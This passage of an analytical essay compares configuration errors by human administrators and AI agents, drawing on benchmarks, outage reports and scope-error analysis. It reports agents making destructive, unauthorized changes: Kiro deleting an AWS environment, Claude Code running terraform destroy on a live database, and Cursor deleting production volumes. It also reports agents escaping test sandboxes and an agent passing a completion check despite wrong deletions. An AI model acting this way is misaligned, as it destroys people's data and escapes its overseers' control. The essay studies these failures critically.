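Agents have improved since those tests. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that their company's agent diagnosed and repaired every fault in its SREGym evaluation. They say that until the past year agents were too quick to declare they had found the answer, a habit Clark and colleagues also recorded. According to Sugue (2026) in *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks*, the monitoring company's model for the same work is competitive with the leading models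 on SREGym at half their cost or less. This supports Tane's premise that checking will become cheap.

The perfect score appears to come from SREGym-Lite, a lighter version of the benchmark, and some of its faults are easy to recognise. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline with no language-model agent. The pipeline collects evidence from the cluster, and a tool called Jev chooses from a list of possible causes. It got 80 of 105 diagnoses right on 21 of the Lite faults, in a median of 14.6 seconds. Devin's result is still stronger, because the pipeline did not have to repair anything.

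Other evidence suggests that real incidents are harder. At AngelList, one of its customers, Devin handled 50% of incidents from start to finish on its own. In Traversal's *ORCA-Bench*, which has 1,079 incidents in a system of 19 services, the best models identified the root cause only 25% of the time. They named an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents.

### Which errors become rarer

The evidence for this view is strongest where settings break a written rule. When the fault is already known and a program enforces the format, almost all such errors disappear from a model's output. Omissions that a checker can identify, such as a missing memory limit, also become much rarer. But rule-breaking settings account for only 13% of the cases Liu and colleagues catalogued.

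In live tests, agents can often find and repair wrong ports, missing settings and other faults that stop a service from working. The tests don't show that agents cause fewer of these faults, because in both SREGym and the Kubernetes study the agent or model starts with something already broken. The operators in Oppenheimer and colleagues' records made most of their errors during routine work. A comparable test would give agents hundreds of routine changes to make on healthy systems and count what they broke. The closest figure so far is the rate at which models added faults while repairing Kubernetes files.

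Misunderstood effects, the largest class in Liu and colleagues' catalogue, remain almost untested. The checkers in the Kubernetes study had no information about what each operator wanted, and SREGym starts after someone has noticed a failure.

SREGym's nearest equivalent is a set of problems that combine a bad application setting with a limit on the application's resources. The agents almost never found the limit, which causes no errors of its own, so here they had the same trouble with silent settings that people have. In one run, an agent blamed a network rule that did not exist.

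SREGym also doesn't score changes unrelated to the fix. In the missing-setting problem, an agent blamed the low memory limit and raised it on a component that had nothing to do with the outage. The benchmark counts such a run as a failure because the front end is still broken. If the agent had also fixed the front end, the run could have passed with the unnecessary change still in place.

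## The view that agents fail in a new way

The SREGym agent that raised an unrelated component's memory limit chose a valid value and had permission to set it, so a checking program would have found nothing wrong. Supporters of the third view expect agent administrators to fail mostly like this, by making valid, permitted changes to things outside their assignment.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) defines the idea formally. Let $P$ be the set of actions that the system permits and $D$ the smaller set that the instructions assign. A violation is an action in $P$ but not in $D$ that changes the state of the system. For the administrator who has to lengthen the time-out on server 7, $D$ contains one edit, while $P$ contains every possible edit on twenty servers. Reading server 8's logs changes nothing, so it isn't a violation, but restarting server 8 is. Kanchi adds three conditions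 to limit the term to real failures: the assignment is explicit, the action sets back somebody else's work, and the actor could have finished its own task without taking that action.

The human catalogues would include few such actions. Yin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues collected settings that did not do what the operator wanted, but restarting server 8 does exactly what the operator wanted. That operator would have no reason to ask for help on a forum. The owner of the affected machine might, but would ask about the symptom. Some of the port conflicts that Liu and colleagues catalogued may have begun this way, when a coworker's new program took over the port. The outage records that Oppenheimer and colleagues used may contain some serious cases, but only under the general heading of operator error. The catalogues therefore can't show that people rarely overstep their assignments.

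### Why permission is wider than assignment

Permissions usually belong to a role, such as project maintainer or incident coordinator, and change slowly, while assignments come with each ticket and can change by the hour. In one of Kanchi's examples, the account that runs a company's automated builds can cancel any job in the project, but the ticket covers only one pipeline, the series of jobs that builds and tests one release. Someone would have to rewrite the access rules for every ticket to make permissions match assignments, and Kanchi writes that no organization does this. It would be even harder during an outage, when nobody knows in advance which component will need changing.

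Kanchi therefore argues that the gap is not a misconfiguration. Human organizations close it with custom and review. Engineers ask a service's owner before changing it, and a second person approves risky changes. If an engineer restarts another team's service without asking, administrators call that an unauthorized change, even though no software prevented it.

Some practitioners think companies leave the gap wider than necessary. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, says engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production (the live systems customers use). Middleton would want peer review for that much access, "AI or not".

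An agent may not know a team's customs, and it often works without a second person to check its changes. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that most businesses have people review an agent's critical decisions, but that many users feel the waiting defeats the purpose of automation. Both reports can be true if companies review only the decisions they consider critical. They may then miss a change that looks routine to the agent but matters a lot to another team. The change won't stand out in the log either, because it is recorded as a permitted action by an authorized account.

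Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, wants to replace some of this review with fixed rules. Wheatley describes its Greenlight service, which became available in preview on December 1. Customers write down limits for their agents, and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will stay within them. The proof covers only these written limits, and much of what keeps an engineer away from another team's server is unwritten.

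Without a written limit, an agent may infer its assignment from what it can reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that entered the real systems of three organizations during tests, largely because they assumed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet.

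### Hochstein's reply to the case for agents on call

Tane's proposal depends on an agent recognising that a problem is beyond it and paging an engineer. Hochstein doubts that agents will always do this. In Hochstein's account, operations work consists of control actions that keep a system healthy, so an agent on call is control automation, like an autopilot. Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems, implies that a controller must be more complex to handle more states of the system. Agents may be complex enough to deal with almost any outage, but that complexity also makes their behaviour hard for people to predict.

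Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents, and to do this they will need permission to act without a person's approval. Eventually they will meet a fault they can't fix, try anyway, and make it worse before any engineer gets involved. The engineer must then understand both a fault that was already too hard for the agents and everything they changed, perhaps while the agents are still issuing commands. Among other comparisons, Hochstein cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which an automatic system repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down against the pilots' efforts.

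The wrong diagnoses and repeated repairs in SREGym fit part of this forecast, but the benchmark's results can't show how often a failed attempt made an outage worse.

Hochstein's evidence that agents behave strangely comes from an OpenAI talk about agents that got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hochstein writes that a colleague who broke through internal security to finish a task would be acting "unreasonably". People are complex too, but they have long practice at predicting one another, and an employee nobody could predict would not keep the job. Hochstein expects better models to be even harder to predict, because they will become more capable without becoming more human-like.

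The example doesn't quite fit the third view. Those agents got past barriers meant to stop them, whereas an administrator that deletes something with its own account meets no barrier. They were also in a test, not running a company's servers. An outage at AWS in December 2025 is a closer match.

### The AWS interruption of December 2025

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a customer-facing AWS system had been down for 13 hours in mid-December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the resources the system ran on. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same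 permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would have. A senior employee called this outage and another one "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told the news site The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The spokesperson also said that Kiro asks for authorization before every action unless the user configures it differently.

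TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The two accounts could both be accurate, since the role may have been too broad and the agent may also have made a destructive choice. The disagreement is mostly about which of these to call the cause.

Amazon's reply resembles the strong form of the first view, that the role made a mistake easy and anyone using it, human or AI, could have made the same one. Xu and colleagues would probably still object to the phrase "user error" and ask why one engineer's role could take down a service without a second check. Amazon moved closer to that position in March 2026, when it said its systems had allowed a user error in a later outage of its retail business to have "broader impact than it should have".

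A supporter of the second view would point to the engineer who failed to notice how much the role allowed and the team that let an agent work unsupervised. But the agent was not tired, and it could have checked what depended on the environment before deleting it. If the Financial Times account is right, the advantages the second view credits to agents did not help here. One incident can't refute a claim about how often agents fail, though, and Amazon did not say in its statements how many changes Kiro made without trouble.

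In the third view, the broad role made the deletion possible but does not explain why Kiro chose it. The engineer held the same role, and none of these accounts mentions a person using it to delete the environment. The blogger rysiek (2026) notes in *Entirely Foreseeable AWS Outages* that rebuilding a production environment can be sound engineering, but that the engineer here apparently neither intended nor expected it. Like Hochstein, rysiek blames complexity, and adds that an agent may respond differently to the same request each time. Engineers can test conventional automation tools such as Ansible and Puppet much more reliably. People are also inconsistent, which is one reason companies have their work reviewed.

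Amazon could settle much of the dispute by publishing the request the engineer gave to Kiro. If the engineer asked for a rebuild, the deletion was within the assignment, and the incident is not evidence for the third view. If the engineer asked for a small repair, the deletion clearly exceeded the assignment. The request may also have been vague. The senior employee said engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue", and an order like that sets no limit on what the agent may change.

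If a correctly configured role would have blocked the deletion, fixing the role removes the problem, as Amazon implies. But if Amazon meant the engineer to be able to rebuild environments, the agent could have done the same damage with the role set correctly. Kiro's logs might show whether the agent had identified the system as live and whether anyone approved the deletion.

An agent's mistaken belief about the system can have the same result as a bad choice. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Anthropic's Claude Code when the agent destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified what was real and what it could safely delete. This was a scope error, because the clean-up was meant to remove duplicates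 but hit the production system. A person running the same clean-up from that laptop could have done the same, and the catalogues of human misconfiguration do include setup mistakes. Grigorev blamed "over-reliance", which is a familiar problem. He said that letting the agent both plan and execute the changes had removed the checks that should have caught the error.

Amazon's response to the December outage is consistent with either view. The company made peer review mandatory for production access. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with simple user error, but companies also add reviews after purely human mistakes. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule applies to an agent's access.

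The retail outages of March 2026 led to a similar argument. Nolan reports that an internal Amazon document initially listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss it. According to Amazon, only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and in that case an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If so, the first view explains that incident better than the third, because the error began with poor documentation.

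### People also make unauthorized changes

Administrators had a name for unauthorized changes before they used AI agents, so the act is not new. Agents could still make them more often, or in situations where people would not.

Suppose an actor attempts $n$ changes a month, a share $u$ of them fall outside the assignment, and reviewers or other safeguards stop a share $r$ of those. The number of scope violations that take effect is

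$$V = n\,u\,(1 - r)$$

Suppose a human team attempts 200 changes a month, 1% of them outside the assignment, and colleagues stop half of those. One violation a month then takes effect. If agents overstep at the same rate but attempt 2,000 changes with no review, 20 take effect. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That could be true per change even if the monthly total rose twentyfold. Speed also makes the damage harder to contain, because an agent can build several more changes on top of a violation before anyone looks.

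A difference in kind would be a more serious problem for prediction, because even an accurate count of human violations would then be a poor guide to what agents do. Some agent behaviour that looks strange has human precedents. *'We may be flying blind'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by the Amazon scientists Gaurav Gupta and Vatshank Chaturvedi on agents that reason for too long without checking the system. The agents' assumptions drift from the system's real state, and they then issue commands based on those assumptions. The operator who wiped the only remaining copy of Oppenheimer and colleagues' data made a similar mistake. Engineers also rebuild environments, as Kiro reportedly chose to do, though usually on purpose and with a plan.

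The reasons agents give for holding back are stronger evidence of a difference in kind. By custom, engineers leave another team's server alone because it belongs to that team, even when the change looks safe. In Kanchi's experiments, two newer models declined to interfere with another agent's work, but cited harm or fairness in about 88% of cases and ownership or scope in only about 28%. An agent that stops only when it foresees harm might restart the accounts department's server in the last week of the quarter if nobody has told it why that is a bad time. However, these were the models' stated reasons in simulated contests, sorted by a keyword rule. Kanchi did not give human engineers the same choice, and they might also have mentioned harm first.

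## Global and local settings

An administrator can change another team's servers without meaning to, because most large systems keep their settings in layers. A value at the top applies to every machine, a value for a group overrides it, and a value for one machine overrides both. Putting a good value in the wrong layer is called a scope error.

Ansible, a tool for configuring many machines at once, works this way. *How to build your inventory* explains that every machine belongs to a group named `all` and usually to smaller groups, some of which sit inside larger ones. Before Ansible changes anything, it works out one final value for each setting on each machine. It uses the machine's own value if there is one. Otherwise, a smaller group's value overrides that of the larger group containing it, and the value for `all` applies only if no other group sets one.

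### The same edit at three levels

Suppose a company has 400 servers in four groups of 100, for web, mail, database and storage. The file for `all` sets a timeout of 30 seconds. The web team needs longer, so the web group's file sets it to 60, and one slow server, web-07, has its own file that sets it to 90. An administrator now changes the timeout to 45 in one of these files.

| File edited | Machines the file covers | Machines whose time-out changes |
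|---|---|---|
| web-07's own file | 1 | 1 |
| The web group's file | 100 | 99 |
| The file for `all` | 400 | 300 |

If nobody had overridden anything, the edit would change 1, 100 or 400 machines. In general, an edit to layer $L$ changes

$$c(L) = |L| - o(L)$$

machines, where $|L|$ is the number of machines the layer covers and $o(L)$ is the number of those that take their value from a more specific layer. For the `all` file, that is 400 minus the 100 web servers.

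The new line looks the same in all three files, so a reviewer has to check the file's name to see which machines it covers, and every other file to see where other settings override it. Deleting a line can also affect many machines. If someone deletes the web group's value, 99 servers drop from 60 seconds to 30, a number that appears nowhere in the file that person edited.

Some rules for choosing between layers are easy to overlook. A server may belong to two groups at the same level, such as `atlanta` and `webservers`. If both set the time-out, Ansible by default uses the value from the group whose name comes later in the alphabet, so renaming a group can change the server's time-out.

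Order also matters when an operator runs one task on both production and staging, the copy of a system that a team uses for tests. If each environment has its own value for `all`, the value from the environment the operator names second on the command line overrides the other, so production servers can receive the staging value.

### Why help forums record so few of these errors

Liu and colleagues catalogued 26 misplaced settings, only 3.2% of their cases, and attribute 11 of them to confusion about complicated file structures. One user edited Apache's main file, `httpd.conf`, but the change had no effect because a second file, `000-default.conf`, overrode it. A MySQL user left out the heading `[mysqld]`, which marks the options below it as settings for the server and not the client program, and MySQL stopped with a fatal error. A third user put a condition after the web-address rule it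 was supposed to limit, and the server returned an error.

None of these settings applied to too many machines. They either had no effect or broke the server the user was working on, so the user knew something was wrong and asked for help. An edit that applies too broadly usually works on the machine that the person who made it is watching, and causes trouble on other people's machines. Many people who post on forums probably run a single server, where the global and local layers cover the same machine. Large companies, which have the most layers, have little reason to post about their outages on public forums.

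A rare kind of error can cause most of the damage. Suppose that 97 out of 100 mistakes affect one machine each, and the other 3 are in a file that 400 machines read. Those 3 account for 1,200 of the 1,297 affected machines, or 93%. Redundancy widens the gap in damage between global and local errors, as it did in the outage records of Oppenheimer and colleagues.

Outage reports fit this reasoning. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) classified by cause the outages that Microsoft's Azure and Google's cloud reported in 2020. Configuration errors were by far the most common cause of outages that hit several regions. Overloads, failing machines, network faults and maintenance accounted for a larger share of outages within single regions. However, the two companies gave no cause for about 46% of the events. Also, a configuration error that takes down several regions could be a bad value set at the correct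 scope rather than a scope error.

Google's outage of June 2, 2019 was a clear scope error. *An update on Sunday's service disruption* (Treynor Sloss, 2019) reports that Google intended a configuration change for a small number of servers in one region. The change reached more servers in several neighbouring regions, which then stopped using over half of their network capacity. About 1% of active Gmail users, or millions of people, had trouble with their accounts.

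Three days later Google Cloud (2019) explained how the change had spread. Maintenance software listed the jobs to stop in one physical location. The list included entire clusters, the logical groups into which Google divides its machines, and some of those clusters also ran network control jobs elsewhere. Two normally harmless settings allowed the software to stop these jobs, and a bug let it stop clusters in several locations at once. The scope error arose when the software translated the physical location into clusters.

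### Cloudflare's route leak

A scope error can arise from one rule on one machine, without several layers of files. This happened at Cloudflare, which carries and protects the traffic of many websites. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to one another which blocks of internet addresses they can deliver traffic to. A route leak occurs when a network announces routes it shouldn't, and so attracts traffic it isn't supposed to carry.

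*Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) describes a configuration change at Cloudflare, which used to send some of the traffic for its Bogotá data center through Miami. Recent upgrades had made this unnecessary, so Cloudflare wanted its Miami router to stop announcing Bogotá's addresses. Nine of the router's policies, which control what it announces to neighbouring networks, referred to a list of those addresses. The change removed that reference from all nine and left the rest of each policy as it was.

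In the policy that Herdes and Strickx reproduce, the rule had accepted a route for announcement only if the route was internal and its addresses were on the Bogotá list. Let $I$ be the set of internal routes and $B$ the set of Bogotá's routes. The deletion changed what the rule accepted:

$$I \cap B \;\longrightarrow\; I$$

The edit had made the rule broader, although it appeared to remove something. The rule was much broader than the word "internal" suggests, because the router's operating system counts any route passed on by another router in the same company as internal, even one that originally came from outside. The correct edit would have removed the whole rule.

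Cloudflare's automation applied the change at 20:25 UTC. The router began to announce every route that Cloudflare shares across its own backbone for IPv6, the newer of the internet's two address systems. For example, it offered Lumen, which carries Cloudflare's traffic to the rest of the internet, routes to Meta's addresses. Other companies' traffic flowed into Miami and congested the link to Atlanta, and at the peak Cloudflare's filters discarded about 12 gigabits of it per second. The network team began investigating after 15 minutes, and after 25 minutes an operator reversed the change by hand and paused the automation.

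This edit changed a single router, so counting machines, as in the 400-server example, would give it a scope of 1. But it also affected customers and outside networks that had nothing to do with Bogotá.

Cloudflare's engineers had made nearly the same mistake by hand in July 2020. According to Cloudflare (2020), they were trying to take some traffic off a congested router in Atlanta, and switched off the address list in a rule instead of the rule itself. The rule then matched every route and gave it a priority of 200, higher than the 100 given to routes to local servers. Traffic from across the backbone went to Atlanta, and Cloudflare's total traffic was down by about half for 27 minutes. Afterwards the company limited how many routes its backbone connections would accept and changed the priority of local routes. These measures protected the backbone, but the 2026 leak went to outside networks.

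People made the first mistake and a conventional automation program made the second. In both cases the router treated a missing condition as no restriction. This is good evidence for the view that software design is to blame, because the behavior remained for more than five years and led to mistakes by two very different operators.

An AI agent might avoid this mistake if it could work out which routes a rule would match after an edit. Comparing the edit with the request would not be enough, because the request was to remove Bogotá and the edit removed only Bogotá, in nine places.

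### The DataTalks.Club deletion

The agent that deleted Alexey Grigorev's course database also issued a command whose scope depended on a separate file. Terraform keeps a state file, which records the real resources it manages, and `terraform destroy` deletes whatever the current state file lists. The same command can therefore remove a test server or all of a company's systems.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev (2026) describes using Claude Code on February 26 to move a new website to AWS. Grigorev added the site to the Terraform setup that already ran the DataTalks.Club course platform. Claude advised keeping the two apart, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

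Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and started to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the operation, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He then told Claude to find the duplicates with the AWS command-line tool and delete only those.

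While Claude worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it to compare the two sets of resources. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform, but Grigorev didn't notice. Claude then reported that it could not finish the job the first way and would use `terraform destroy` because that would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found that logical and let it continue.

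The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the live platform, along with the automatic backups. AWS found a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

The command would probably have deleted only the duplicates if Claude had run it before swapping the state files. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step. Claude could have first read the state file, which it had just unpacked. Seeing the production database listed there would have shown that the plan was wrong.

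Several of the errors were human. Ignorance can't explain them, because Grigorev teaches Terraform and says in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that this is the embarrassing part. The agent switched from deleting named items to deleting everything on a list, just after it had changed the list. Its assignment was to delete only duplicates, so the scope error was also a scope violation.

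### Mistaking production for staging

Two months later an agent made a more direct mistake about environments. PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms, had given the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in staging. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent hit a credential problem and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the production database and its backups. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and that the data has since been restored.

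When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not read how Railway's volumes work across environments. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what they were, but the guess matches the scope error, and the failure to read the documentation shows that an agent able to read the whole manual may not do so. The software also made the error easier to make. PocketOS's founder complained that Railway's access tokens worked in every environment, and Railway said the agent had used an old interface that lacked its usual delay on deletions.

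Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this kind of behaviour with 69 routine operations tasks, such as rolling back a staging release or deleting old files. They based the tasks on real incidents and documented tool behaviour. Each task has one correct action and always starts from the same simulated environment. The instructions come in 32 versions, which differ in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they identify the target, and whether they place the work on a contained system or on a shared or production one. A program compares the environment before and after each run. It records a wrong target if the agent changed something it should have left alone, and excessive scope if the action was broader or more destructive than necessary.

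The study tested five combinations of three models and the programs that operate them. Depending on the combination, the agents chose a wrong target, exceeded the necessary scope, or both in 27 to 46% of all runs. Among runs in which the agent acted, the figure was 56 to 68%.

Excessive scope was most common when the instruction's target was vague. It occurred in 31.4% of the runs with an action when the instruction named a unique target, and in 87.0% when the instruction was vaguest, with a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several candidates. The agents usually picked a plausible candidate from what they found nearby.

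Agents acted almost as often when the instruction described a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it described a contained one (65.5%). They asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but only a few more when the setting was more dangerous, perhaps because a dangerous setting leaves no obvious fact to ask for.

Ji and colleagues also compared tasks by what the agent had to change. For tasks involving a single object, such as a branch of code or an old build file, the share of runs with excessive scope ranged from 14.4% to 37.6% across seven groups. The share was higher when the agent had to use a mechanism that many services share, for example to silence one alert or shorten how long the system keeps one log. It was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. These tasks are the nearest experimental counterpart to editing the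 file for `all` when the task concerns one server. The 77.2% is a rough figure because the group is small (the paper lists seven tasks in one place and mentions three in another).

The experiment has no human participants, and most of its instructions are deliberately vague, so these percentages don't measure how often agents make mistakes in ordinary work. The models were also small, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, and current models may do much better. But a stronger model from the same period failed a similar test. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was casually asked to clean up a folder of five files. Only two were junk, but the agent deleted all five, including the only copy of the passwords for a production system. It still passed the test's check for task completion because the junk was gone.

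### How far scope errors transfer

Putting a setting in the wrong layer has the same consequences whether a person or an agent does it, because Ansible applies the same rules whoever edits the file. A time-out in the file for `all`, for example, reaches the same machines either way. It is still unknown how often agents choose the wrong layer, which is the chance $f_t$ of falling into this trap.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared people and agents directly, though it measured habits that make scope errors worse rather than the errors themselves. It matched 2,645 pairs of proposed changes to Terraform files for AWS, one by an agent and one by a person, and checked them for signs of poor practice. Its examples include keeping the state file on a local disk and putting all of a system's resources in one file, which closely resemble the two conditions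 behind the DataTalks.Club deletion. The study found no detectable difference in how often agents and people introduced such problems overall. Agents seem to have learned these habits from human code, at least when they write files that someone will review.

Ji and colleagues found that small models often make changes that are too broad when a target is vague or a mechanism is shared, and that mentioning production does little to prevent this. The controlled evidence on these errors covers only agents, so nobody can say whether people would do better on the same tasks. An experienced administrator would probably ask which server "the old one" meant, but might already know.

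The evidence that agents make these errors in real companies comes from incidents such as those at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. These incidents establish that the errors happen and can destroy live data. Like the human catalogues and the reports from Cloudflare and Google, accounts of these incidents leave out the changes that went well.

Agents could reduce these errors with a check that people seldom have time for. Before each edit, an agent could list every machine that would receive the new value and compare the list with its assignment. But a correct list may be out of date by the time the agent acts, as Grigorev's state file was. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (2026) describes clouds in which several people and agents plan changes at once, each with a partial view of the infrastructure they share.

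## Silent defaults and ignored settings

Even when a configuration edit reaches the right machines, the software can silently change or ignore the new setting. This happens in at least four ways, and a check that detects one can miss another.

### Replaced, misread and unused values

The simplest case is a value that the software replaces. OpenLDAP accepts an `index_intlen` between 4 and 255. When Xu and colleagues set it to 300, the server used 255. For any value $v$ in the file, the server uses

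$$v' = \min(\max(v, 4), 255)$$

so 3,000 also becomes 255, and 0 becomes 4. Developers have a reason to write code like this, because a server that corrects a bad value can keep running. Hadoop falls back on values in its own source code to avoid a crash, according to Liu and colleagues.

Software can also misread a value. In the version of Squid that Xu and colleagues tested, the code for 73 on/off parameters treated every value except "on" as off, so an operator who wrote `yes` or `enable` switched the feature off. Squid's developers have since fixed all 73. The commercial storage system ignored the letters in `512MB` and applied its default unit, which made the setting 512 gigabytes. It also read a log size of `9G` as 9 bytes.

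In the third case, the software reads the value correctly but never uses it, because another setting is off. PostgreSQL can briefly delay saving a transaction so that it can write several to disk together, and `commit_siblings` sets how many other transactions must be active before it waits. The code checks this number only if `fsync`, which forces data onto the disk, is on, so changing `commit_siblings` has no effect when `fsync` is off.

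### A missing value that meant everything

In the fourth case, software read a missing value as "all", which caused an outage at Cloudflare a month after the route leak. Some Cloudflare customers own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and have Cloudflare announce them to the rest of the internet. Staff had been removing prefixes from this service by hand, and Cloudflare wanted to automate the job as part of a programme to make its changes safer. Its engineers wrote a task that regularly checked the address database for prefixes awaiting removal and then removed them (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

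The task sent the query `/v1/prefixes?pending_delete`, which named the condition but didn't set a value, as `pending_delete=true` would have. The server read the missing value as an empty string. It searched for pending deletions only when the string was not empty, so it returned every prefix in the service. The task treated everything on the list as awaiting removal and began deleting.

The deletions started at 17:56 UTC, and an engineer stopped the task at 18:46. In those 50 minutes Cloudflare withdrew about 1,100 of the service's 4,306 prefixes, and customers' services at those addresses became unreachable. About 800 prefixes were back by around 20:20, some because customers announced them again from Cloudflare's dashboard. The other 300 or so had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers finished restoring those at 23:03. Tuber and Trumic say the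 incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline adds up to 5 hours and 7 minutes.

Cloudflare's tests had covered the steps a customer would follow, but not a task that changed customers' data on its own. A router in the January leak had treated a missing condition as no restriction, and here a database server treated a missing value the same way. Cloudflare now plans to standardise how its software writes such flags, as the first view recommends, which would make a malformed request easier to catch. A person removing one customer's prefix would probably have been suspicious of a list of 4,306. The task had no information about how long the list should be, and an agent would need to be told or to work it out.

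### Looking for settings that do nothing

In *Static Detection of Silent Misconfigurations with Deep Interaction Analysis*, Zhang, Piskac and colleagues (2021) searched configuration files directly for silent failures, so they could find ones that no operator had reported. They focused on settings that have no effect, usually because of another setting.

In one example, an Apache user wanted to admit visitors from one country but block certain proxy servers there. The configuration file had a line for each purpose, but it also had the line `order deny,allow`, which makes Apache apply the denials first and the permissions second. The proxies were in the permitted country, so the second step let them back in. In another example, a user's rules for redirecting web addresses did nothing because the file didn't include the `RewriteEngine` setting, which is off by default.

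The tool ConfigX first fills in the default value for every setting the user left out. It then traces the software's source code to find which parts of the program each setting controls. If one setting keeps another's code from running, or overwrites its result, ConfigX records a rule. It discards the rule if the program could never reach both pieces of code in the same run. ConfigX produced 151 rules for Apache, PostgreSQL and the file-transfer server vsftpd. Applied to 457 configuration files, the rules flagged 2,233 silent misconfigurations.

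Zhang and colleagues reported a random sample of 160 misconfigurations to the files' owners. Nineteen owners replied, and 16 of them confirmed the problem, though one of the 16 had left the useless setting in place on purpose as a note to colleagues. The misconfigurations in this part of the study had lasted more than two years on average, and one had lasted more than five.

The total of 2,233 is probably too high. Zhang and colleagues checked the rules by hand and found no false alarms, but two of their published vsftpd examples look wrong. In one, ConfigX reports that a setting overwrites another's result, but the quoted code uses `|=`, which adds a flag and keeps the existing ones. In the other, ConfigX reports that an idle time-out of 600 seconds has no effect, but the quoted code never uses the number 600, so any code that applies the time-out must be elsewhere. The Apache examples are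 more convincing, but vsftpd accounts for 1,005 of the 2,233 cases, so a few bad rules could inflate the total a lot.

The researchers also read 27 forum questions about silent misconfigurations in Apache. In 19 of them the software had printed nothing, and in the other 8 its messages were not useful. The researchers found these questions by searching for words such as "silent", so the counts are weak evidence of how common silent misconfigurations are.

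Liu and colleagues did not use such a search term. In 317 of their 823 cases (38.5%), a misunderstood setting failed without an error message. They seem to have counted a whole category as silent, because the category for software that accepted a setting and then behaved differently from what the user expected also contains 317 cases. The other 36 misunderstood settings made software slow or insecure, which doesn't usually trigger an error message either, so the true share could be a little higher.

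### How agents respond to a false success

An agent's work often ends when a tool reports success, so unlike a human administrator, it isn't around the next week when a colleague complains that the site is slow. But people often miss the signs too, as shown by misconfigurations that survive for years.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment. The researchers first sent queries with slightly wrong filter names to 15 public research databases. Ten ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for the unfiltered query, marked as a success. The largest error was a count 691 times too high. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial services that agents use as tools, calls this a "silent drop". Cloudflare's server made the same kind of error when it dropped the condition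 on deletions.

Dip and colleagues then asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The agents used a server that silently returned wrong counts, for example by ignoring a condition. Seven open models reported a wrong number in 74.0% of these runs, and three GPT-5.6 models did so in 59 to 89%.

The agents could have detected the fault with two more queries. Let $N$ be the count the server returns. For any two conditions $A$ and $B$,

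$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A)$$

Suppose 120 records meet $A$ and 30 of them also meet $B$. A working server returns 30 records for "$A$ and $B$" and 90 for "$A$ but not $B$", which add up to 120. A server that ignores $B$ returns 120 both times, for a total of 240. The same check applies to Cloudflare's clean-up task. If the list of prefixes awaiting deletion is as long as the list of all prefixes, either every customer is leaving or the filter did not work.

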